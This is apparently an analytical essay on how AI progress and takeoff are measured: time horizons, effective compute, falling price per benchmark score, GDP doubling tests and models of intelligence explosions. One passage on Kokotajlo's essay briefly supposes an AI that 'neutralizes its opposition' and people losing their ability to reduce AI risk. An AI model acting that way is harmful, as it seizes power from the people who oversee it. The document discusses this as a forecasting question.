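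The other argument is that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If such an AI will exist by some date, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is valid, but it gives no reason to expect that to happen soon, because the horizon could double every four months for another twenty years and then become infinite in a week.

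It also isn't clear that an AI as good as people would have an infinite horizon. People fail at long tasks too. Lewis cites a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half for METR's own human testers, so an AI that matched them at every length would have the same one. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gets around this by comparing AI with people at each task length, instead of holding AI to a fixed 50%. If both success curves are logistic, they cross where

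log₂ t = (α_AI − α_human)/(β_AI − β_human).

When an AI that is better at short tasks loses reliability with length almost as slowly as people do, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. Comparing AI with people is reasonable, and a fixed 50% success threshold may well understate how fast AI is catching up. But the resulting horizon in minutes is nearly useless, because a tiny error in either β can multiply it by thousands. The post acknowledges that the horizons are very sensitive to the human data, although a stronger human baseline moved the projected date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

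### A vertical line on the graph

In the logistic formula, the horizon becomes infinite if β falls to zero. Suppose α stays at 3, so that the AI keeps completing 95% of one-minute tasks, and β falls by 0.1 a year.

| Year | β | 50% horizon | Chance of success at an 8-hour task | Log-odds at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 32 minutes | 9% | −2.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 64 minutes | 19% | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 hours | 36% | −0.6 |
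| 4 | 0.3 | 17 hours | 58% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 546 hours | 77% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | about 2,000 years | 89% | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0 | infinite | 95% | 3.0 |

The horizon goes from half an hour to infinity in six years, and the line on METR's logarithmic graph becomes vertical. Over the same period, the log-odds of completing an eight-hour task rise by 0.9 every year, and the yearly gains in percentage points shrink from year 4 on. The log-odds for any other task length above one minute also rise in equal yearly steps. The line can therefore become vertical even when progress is steady at all these task lengths.

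There is little sign so far that β is falling in this way. Giving all AIs the same β predicted new tasks better than giving each its own, and the opposite would be expected if β differed much between them. A slow decline could still have been missed, because estimates for individual AIs are noisy.

A line can also rise almost vertically because the test has run out of hard tasks. The longest tasks in METR's public data take people about 30 hours. Once a model completes more than half of those, its horizon lies beyond the data and depends only on the shape of the fitted curve. With α at 4, a β of 0.30 means 68% success on 30-hour tasks and a horizon of 172 hours, while a β of 0.25 means 79% success and a horizon of 1,092 hours. If the set contained ten such tasks, one more success could raise the horizon from about a month of full-time work to more than six months.

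If METR had enough long tasks to measure the rise directly, a vertical line would show that AI no longer failed at tasks because they were long, though it would still fail at some for other reasons. Companies could then give AI month-long projects almost as readily as day-long ones, which could suddenly change what AI is worth to them for work that can't be divided. The time between reaching 50% success on day-long tasks and reaching it on month-long ones is also a passage time, so rescaling the axis could not lengthen it.

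An analyst would have to look at the chance of success on tasks of a fixed length to find out whether ability had sped up as well. Nguyen and Fithian plot the log-odds of success for seven lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. In the case shown in the table above, those lines would stay straight while the horizon went to infinity. If they turned sharply upward on the same date as the horizon, the models would have started to improve faster at tasks they had already been attempting for years.

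## Performance measured in computing power and cost

METR expresses the performance of AI agents in human working time. Other researchers express performance as how much more computation an older method would need to match a newer one, or as the cost of reaching a given score. Computing power and money are measured on ratio scales, and both measures require only a way to tell when two systems perform equally well. They therefore avoid the main weakness of benchmark scores and index points, whose spacing is partly a convention. But the results still depend on which test is used to match the systems and on the size of the systems.

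### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten more points on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts both into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new method's performance. To find it, a researcher trains a model with the new method, estimates how much compute the old method would need to perform equally well, and divides that estimate by the compute the new method used.

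If a new method achieves with 10²⁴ operations what takes the old one 3 × 10²⁴, k is 3. It is 3 whether the researcher records the result as a loss, an accuracy or a rating, as long as systems that tie on one of these also tie on the others. To prove this, let P_old(C) and P_new(C) be the performance that each method reaches with compute C. Then k is the solution of

P_old(kC) = P_new(C).

Suppose we replace every performance p with f(p), where f is any strictly increasing function. The two sides of the equation are then equal exactly when they were equal before, because f never gives two different performances the same number. The rescaled equation therefore has the same solutions, and k is unchanged. The proof also works for a strictly decreasing f, which covers loss, where lower is better.

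The claim that k is 3 is therefore meaningful even if performance is only on an ordinal scale. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use the same idea to study video games. In the shooting game StarPilot, an AI needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues replace the score with the least compute that any model in a family needs to reach it, and call this intrinsic performance. It varies much more regularly with model size and amount of practice than the raw score does.

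The conversion can hide sudden changes, because the performance of the best models on the new scale rises in exact proportion to compute by definition. If models trained with one method suddenly learned arithmetic at a certain size, their test scores would jump but their intrinsic performance would not.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes it as the raw computation needed to reach the same performance without new algorithms. If a model is trained with 10²⁵ operations and better methods give a gain of 3, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

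Performance can be measured by the number of operations a reference method would need to match it. If a method uses C operations, the reference method needs kC. This measure has a true zero, and it is a ratio scale if k is the same at every level of compute. Changing the reference method then changes only the unit. Performance also depends only on log C + log k, which is the additive structure that conjoint measurement tests for, with compute and method as the two factors.

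Some methods don't fit this structure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many innovations have small or even negative benefits in small training runs and larger benefits in big ones. If a method does worse than its predecessor at one size and better at another, the two can't be ranked without specifying the size of the training run.

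In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the gain from one major innovation, the transformer, varies with model size. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, a leading type of language model before transformers, and subtracted from each model's loss an estimate of the error that no model can remove. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Most later improvements to the transformer gave about the same gain at every size tested.

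The fitted curves for remaining loss were 86.2·C^(−0.093) for transformers and 39.7·C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. Setting them equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows as the transformer's compute to the power 1.39 (0.093/0.067). A tenfold increase in transformer compute therefore counts as a 24-fold increase in LSTM compute. Because changing the reference design is a power transformation, effective compute is on a log-interval scale here. That scale supports claims about a change of pace but not about the pace itself.

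The growth of k depends even more on the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody discovers anything new in that time, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at 2.

When k is not a simple power of compute, even an apparent change of pace may not be real. Around 2022, developers learned from the Chinchilla study that they had been training overly large models on too little data. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the new recipe saves compared with the old one.

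| Compute under the old recipe | Gain from the new recipe | Compute under the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²² | 3.4 | 2.9 × 10²¹ |
| 10²⁴ | 17.6 | 5.7 × 10²² |

Suppose a developer uses the new recipe throughout and makes its training runs four times as large every year. If its performance is measured by the compute the old recipe would need to match it, the first hundredfold increase takes 31 months and the second takes 26. Progress appears to speed up by about a fifth, even though the developer's method and the growth rate of its spending stay the same.

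### Different tests and unreachable scores

The proof covers different ways of writing down one result, but two systems can tie on one benchmark and not on another. Davidson and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. The gain was more than 3,900 on instruction following and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many others. Any single figure for InstructGPT would depend on how the benchmarks are weighted.

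Many of these gains are only lower bounds because researchers had few systems to compare. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat the largest GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so k was more than 20, but nobody had trained a GPT-3 large enough to match Toolformer.

Researchers can fill such a gap by extending a fitted curve, but this reintroduces the assumptions that matching was supposed to avoid. The largest LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had about 20 million parameters. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012 from all the innovations they considered. They then varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. If the curves still had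 to match the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The constrained range is more sensible because the other includes curves that contradict the experiments, but its upper end is still 74 times its lower end.

The old method can't reach some scores with any amount of compute. For example, a model without web access can't reliably report the result of an election held after its training. If the new method can, no finite k exists, so effective compute is undefined for that task. The measure therefore fails for advances that make a new kind of task possible, which are some of the most important.

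Compute used at answer time also complicates the comparison. One technique has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and a second model pick the best. Davidson and colleagues put the gain, k, at more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer takes 200 times as much computation. For example, a model might take 10²⁴ operations to train and normally use 10¹⁴ per answer. With the technique, it would use 2 × 10¹⁶ per answer. If k is 26, matching that performance by training alone would take 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the larger model would use roughly five times the normal amount per answer. The technique would therefore use less computation in total up to about 1.3 billion answers, and more after that. A useful estimate of k has to specify how much computation each system may use per answer.

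### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the growth of k over time as methods improve. Gundlach and colleagues cite an early estimate by Hernandez and Brown, who found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed a historical collection of published results. Gundlach and colleagues report its total as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, with k doubling about every eight months.

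More recent estimates for leading models are higher. Epoch AI combined the capability scale of Ho and colleagues with data on training compute, then statistically separated the effect of larger training runs from that of better software. By this estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gain from training methods at about threefold a year. It adds another threefold for improvements after the main training run, based on an informal estimate from Anthropic. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

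| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | labelling images | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | training language models | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | the same, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1-fold |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | around 2025 | training methods only | 3-fold |
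| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | around 2025 | including later improvements | 9-fold |
| Epoch AI | up to 2025 | leading models at equal capability | 6-fold |

The estimates differ in large part because they include different things. Language-model loss, for instance, doesn't reflect most of the benefit of teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though they use much more computation per answer.

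Much of the estimated gain also depends on the size of the training run. For runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain may have been about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. For large runs, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain and attribute 88% of it, measured in logarithms, to the transformer and the new recipe for balancing model size and data. Estimates for the transformer alone also vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 77-fold for runs of the size common in 2017.

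Historical data also contain a bias. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that the size of a training run and its measured efficiency are correlated in the published record, and that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by a factor of about ten. Experiments avoid this bias, but they miss unpublished innovations, and results from small experiments may not hold in large runs. Multiplying the gains from separate experiments can also exaggerate the total. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9 from improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7.

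The rise from 2.8-fold to sixfold a year is weak evidence that algorithmic progress has sped up, because the two estimates use different measures of performance and different sets of models. Epoch's estimate may also depend on the spacing of its capability scale. If an analyst assumes that tenfold more compute always adds the same number of capability units, stretching one part of the scale changes the estimated contribution of software. Comparing only models with equal capability scores would avoid this problem. The best test of a speed-up would use the same benchmark, reference method and training-run size throughout.

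### Larger runs and better methods

A sudden rise in test scores can come from a larger training run, a better method or both. Suppose the best model so far took 10²⁵ operations to train, and a new one performs as well as the old method would with 10²⁶ operations.

| What changed | Compute of the new model | Gain from the method | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the run | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁶ |
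| Only the method | 10²⁵ | 10 | 10²⁶ |
| Both | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 | 10²⁶ |

Graphs of benchmark scores or of effective compute alone show the same jump in all three cases. An analyst has to plot training compute and k separately to tell them apart, and the hardware adjustment for AlphaGo was a similar attempt. A developer that has just increased its spending on a training run tenfold may not be able to do so again, and rivals can see roughly what it would cost to catch up. But if the jump came from a better method, other developers can get the same gain without new chips once they learn of it, and AI that helps with research may find the next such method sooner.

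When compute and methods both change, the split between their contributions may depend on how it is calculated. Davidson describes how a company could calculate its gain from better methods in the third case. It looks up how much compute last year's methods would need to match the new model (10²⁶ operations) and divides by what it used (3 × 10²⁵), which gives about 3.3. It could also train a smaller model with the new methods and last year's 10²⁵ operations. In Davidson's made-up example, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, so the gain is 2.5. The total gain is tenfold either way. In the first calculation, the larger run contributes 3-fold and the better methods 3.3-fold. In the second, the methods contribute 2.5-fold and tripling the run contributes 4-fold, because the new methods benefit more from size than the old ones do.

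The second calculation is better for estimating what a discovery would have achieved with the computers already available. Davidson thinks the difference between the two calculations is usually small when companies recalculate the gain every few months, because training runs don't grow much in that time. It becomes large when analysts compare today's models with a method from ten years ago.

Splitting effective compute into training compute and methods also shows how much faster methods must improve to change the overall pace. The two factors multiply, so their logarithmic growth rates add. If each contributes one unit of growth a year, the total is two. Doubling the total to four without faster growth in training compute requires three units from methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the required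 speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times.

### Whether a tenfold gain is large

A tenfold gain in effective compute is not enough to determine how much more a system can do. On the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, it reduces the removable part of the loss by 19% at every scale, but the effect on a benchmark can vary from nothing to most of the available points. Du and colleagues, for instance, found that some exam scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold.

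The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 gives a rough sense of how large a tenfold gain is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that GPT-4, released about four years after GPT-2, had between 100,000 and a million times its effective training compute. If each tenfold step counts equally, a tenfold gain is a fifth or a sixth of that gap. With improvements made after training, the total increase was closer to ten million times, which makes a tenfold gain about a seventh of the gap.

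The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives another rough estimate of the effect of a tenfold gain in effective compute. They found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute grows about fourfold a year and software efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows about 25-fold. A tenfold gain then takes between eight and nine months, during which the best models gain about 0.4 units. In the relationship that Ho and colleagues fitted between their scale and METR's measurements, that corresponds to a time horizon about four times as long.

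These conversions average past trends, and the next tenfold gain could be worth much more or less. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) notes that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different forecasts. Effective compute is a good measure of how much developers have increased compute and improved methods, but it can't show at what level AI becomes able to do a scientist's job.

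### The falling cost of a fixed score

Analysts can measure cost by the same kind of matching. They pick a score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and plot the price. Rescaling the score doesn't change which models reach the chosen level, so the price series stays the same.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later, a 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year.

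How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the benchmark and the score. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The cost of a newly reached score fell 75-fold a year at first, but two years later it was falling only 4.7-fold a year. One explanation they offer is that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. Because prices fall fastest for new scores, adding several of them to an average would raise the average rate of decline even if no individual price fell faster than before.

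Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower price decline of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms by using models with downloadable weights. Any company can offer these models, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year. This figure reflects efficiency in running models, which can improve at a different rate from efficiency in training them.

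Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as older levels of performance became cheap, because the best models were larger and used more computation to reason. *The Price of Progress* also finds that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per test. This estimate compares two slopes in log-odds, so it depends on the spacing of the scale, unlike the price of a fixed score.

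A price index that covers models of different quality also depends on that spacing. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared two indices of the price per token from January 2025 to July 2026. An index that followed the price of each model fell by about 7% a year. It missed most of the improvement because new models were more capable but sold at similar prices. An index that adjusted for capability, using a scale fitted to benchmark scores, fell by about 40% a year. This is far slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline, partly because their series tracks only the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale.

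Zhu then removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed (the old and new ranks had a correlation of 0.998). But under two of three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 and 0.51, about as much as the entire main estimate of 0.51. As with the Epoch index, the distances between models were uncertain even though the ranking was stable.

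Even a reliable price for a benchmark score may be a poor guide to the price of useful work, which can include the cost of failed attempts and human checking. Zhu also estimated the price per completed task but, after adjusting for quality, could not establish that it had fallen. The test was weak because Zhu had only one measurement of tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months.

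## Takeoff defined by economic growth, research feedback and milestones

Some definitions of takeoff refer directly to the point when AI begins to transform the economy or run its own development, which training compute and prices don't show. These definitions start from the growth of world output, equations for AI that improves AI, or the time between named achievements, rather than from a score for general ability.

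### Doublings of world output

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, so two people could agree on what happened and still disagree about how long the takeoff lasted.

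In 2018 Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, because AI that can double output in a year should arrive some years after weaker AI that can raise growth to around 50%.

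Doubling times are meaningful only on a ratio scale. If output grows by 15% a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth, it rises by 75% over the first four years, short of doubling, so takeoff is fast. But the square of output rises by 32% a year and triples over those four years, so the same test applied to the square would classify takeoff as slow. On a log-interval scale, both measures are equally valid, so the test gives no single answer. World output avoids this problem because two identical economies together produce twice as much as one, which rules out squaring.

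Real economies are not identical, however, and adding up different goods requires prices. Suppose people spend half their money on computing services and half on everything else. Computing services become 100 times cheaper, and people buy 100 times as much of them and the same amount of everything else. Output has risen about 50-fold at the old prices but 1.98-fold at the new prices, just short of a doubling. The geometric mean of the two, a common compromise, gives a tenfold rise. Each method produces a ratio scale, but the result of Christiano's test can depend on which method is used. New goods are harder to measure, because a product that didn't exist last year has no old price. Statisticians must either guess one or start counting the product after it appears, which leaves out the gain from its invention.

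Under this test, a takeoff can also count as "slow" even if AI grows very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces about as much as people do. AI output then rises from 1 to 3 while human output stays near 1, so the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling begins, AI contributed about 1% of output. If human output grows at 3% a year, the economy grows about 2.2-fold over those four years, so takeoff is slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces about half as much as people. The economy has grown only 1.7-fold in the preceding four years, so takeoff is fast.

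### Does output rise too late?

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that world output is only loosely connected to what people worry about. The event that matters to Kokotajlo is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Speeding up the world economy may require cheap AI, new factories and changes in regulation, while a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to take control of a political faction.

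Kokotajlo describes cases in which Christiano's test gives misleading results in each direction. In one, useful AI takes years to spread through the economy, and people see it coming and can learn from smaller failures. But by the time early products show up in output, far more powerful AI exists, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. This takeoff counts as fast under the test despite the years of warning. In the other, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes its opposition but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which counts as slow.

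Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output growth only picked up significantly around 1850. In a forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic argued that growth of 0.14% a year was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo answered that the point of no return had passed by 1700 anyway.

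Christiano was not convinced either, according to Kokotajlo. One reason was that AI products could have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies might deploy each generation widely before a substantially better one exists. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, countered with evidence that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly restructuring and can lower output at first.

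Kokotajlo's objection is strong, but it concerns construct validity and doesn't make Christiano's definition useless. World output is a reasonable thing to bet on for someone interested in the economy, but a poor guide for a government that wants to know how much warning it will get. Kokotajlo would instead judge takeoff by whether small failures come before catastrophic ones, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are near the frontier, and how strange the world has become. These are closer to what such a government cares about, but Kokotajlo admits they lack precise criteria.

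### Intelligence that feeds on itself

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to far beyond human intelligence, in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. His argument relies on the proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad (2024) quotes and criticizes this thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If every generation can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 25 generations multiply intelligence by about 11. But "10% more intelligent" presupposes a ratio scale of intelligence, which nobody has developed.

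In a 2013 essay on the subject, Yudkowsky asked about the returns to reinvested cognition, meaning how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. He drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. Davidson and Houlden (2025) report in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that he expected an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

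A simple equation captures the feedback:

dI/dt = aI^r.

Here I is intelligence, a is a positive constant, and r describes how strongly current intelligence affects the speed of further gains. If r is 1, intelligence grows exponentially. If r is below 1, it grows more slowly than that. If r is above 1, it reaches infinity at a finite time,

t* = I₀^(1−r) / (a(r − 1)),

where I₀ is the starting level. With r = 2, I₀ = 1 and a = 1 per year, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t). Intelligence doubles in the first six months, again in the next three, again in the next month and a half, and becomes infinite after one year.

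Suppose another analyst measures intelligence by J = I^p, with p positive. By the chain rule,

dJ/dt = pI^(p−1) · aI^r = paJ^(1 + (r−1)/p).

The new exponent, 1 + (r − 1)/p, is above 1 exactly when r is. Squaring I, for instance, turns an exponent of 2 into 1.5 and 0.5 into 0.75. Whether the exponent exceeds 1 is therefore meaningful on a log-interval scale, but its exact value isn't.

Taking the logarithm changes more. If I grows exponentially, log I grows linearly, so the claim that intelligence grows exponentially is true on only one of the two scales. But if I grows without limit by some date, so does log I, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains. The same is true of any increasing rescaling that has no upper limit and keeps finite values finite. In the example with r = 2, log I equals −log(1 − t), which also becomes infinite after one year. Thorstad cites a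 model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Rescaling can change how long the doubling and the thousandfold growth take, but intelligence still becomes infinite at 18 months.

Switching to a scale with an upper limit removes the infinity. If I = 1/(1 − t), then 1 − 1/I = t, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the year. An ordinal scale permits this relabelling, so order alone can't distinguish an explosion from steady progress towards a maximum. Ord compares such cases to coordinate singularities in physics, infinities that come from the choice of coordinates. For example, the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, but nothing else about the machine has to be infinite. Anyone who predicts growth to infinity therefore needs a reason to care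 about a measure with no maximum.

### The time around the loop

No finite stretch of data can confirm that a measure will become infinite at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the simple feedback equation, this would suggest an exponent above 1, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure stays finite at every date. Whether it becomes infinite depends on how the growth rate behaves at levels nobody has reached.

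AI development also proceeds in steps, because a new system can't contribute to research until someone has built and deployed it. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, and shows that growth to infinity in finite time requires infinitely many generations whose lengths add up to a finite total. Generations of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. If no generation can take less than three months, the total is infinite, however much each generation improves on the last.

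Suppose each generation doubles I, and the first takes 12 months, the second 6, and every later one 3. After 18 months, I doubles every three months, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth. A minimum generation time of this kind is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that training runs can now take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

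Generation time is one of the few quantities in this theory that an outsider could check without a capability scale, because measuring it requires only dates. Ord suggests that companies might have to report it. That is a good suggestion, but shorter generations are evidence of faster progress only if each one still improves on the last by about as much as before.

### Returns to software research

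Recent models replace intelligence with the efficiency of AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses that name for a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software while the hardware stays the same. The standard equation comes from the economics of innovation. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as

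(1/A) · dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ,

where A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The exponent λ is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort. This literature also writes it as r, but it is not the exponent in the feedback equation. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too, which requires A^β to grow as fast as E^λ. Efficiency then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort, so an r of 1.4 means 1.4 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort.

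Unlike the feedback exponent, this r can move across 1 when the scale changes. If B = A^p, then

(1/B) · dB/dt = pθB^(−β/p)E^λ.

If efficiency is measured as A^p instead of A, β becomes β/p, so r is multiplied by p. An r of 0.8 for A becomes 1.6 for A², because each doubling of A is two doublings of A².

The threshold of 1 still has a definite meaning, because efficiency also determines research effort once AI does all the research. Effort is then E = cA, where c is the available computing power and A is the research labour that each unit of it supplies. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ exceeds β, which is the same as r being above 1. An analyst who uses B = A² has to write effort as c√B and gets a threshold of 2 for B, but makes the same predictions. The threshold is 1 only on the scale where doubling A doubles research labour.

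Many estimates of r use another scale. Epoch AI's best data are for the chess program Stockfish. Researchers converted each gain in Elo points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and they estimate an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. The median estimates for four other areas of software exceed 1, but by less than the margin of error. The computer vision data measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a system needs. Neither quantity multiplies research labour directly, and Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 isn't always meaningful for such measures.

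Davidson and Houlden convert one of these estimates to the right scale. They start from an r of about 1.4 for training efficiency in computer vision. More efficient training also allows more capable models, and they judge that doubling training efficiency has about the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. This power transformation, with p = 2, raises r to 2.8. Including improvements made after training raises it to 4. Accounting for fixed computing power and for ideas running out then lowers it to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

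The result depends heavily on the conversion. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a p of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. If the later adjustments scale in proportion, the final r would be 1.0 with the first figure and 1.5 with the second. The central estimate is therefore too close to the threshold to show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Computing power for experiments may matter even more. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But Ho and Whitfill (2025), who made these estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also calculate that limited computing power cuts r about threefold, to below 1. In that calculation, labour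 accounts for only a third of research input, so doubling labour alone raises the input by 26%.

Whitfill and Wu, in *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor in AI research*, consider a more severe case, in which labour is a poor substitute for computing power. Adding AI researchers then cannot raise research input above a ceiling, and an r above 1 no longer implies an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because nobody knows how well small experiments predict what works in large models.

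### A burst without an explosion

Whether r is above or below 1 matters less for the first year than one might expect. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(k(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where k is about 0.3 on their median assumptions. They assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would at first make this about eight times faster, so the first doubling would take 11 days. They define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. The table applies the formula with r held constant.

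| r | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 19 |
| 1.0 | the same | 32 |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | unlimited, within 11 months |

The recent pace is four doublings a year. Even the lowest value of r in Davidson and Houlden's range gives twice that pace, and an r of 0.8 gives almost five years of software progress in one year. The infinity in the last row appears only because r is held constant. In their full model, r falls as software approaches a limit. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of overall progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten.

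These results depend heavily on the initial speed-up, which is largely a matter of judgement. Davidson and Houlden cite five AI researchers whose estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that AI may approach the human level, but criticizes the assumption that growth would stay explosive while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Research usually gets harder as it goes on. For example, chip makers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by vastly increasing their research effort, as the productivity of that research fell 18-fold.

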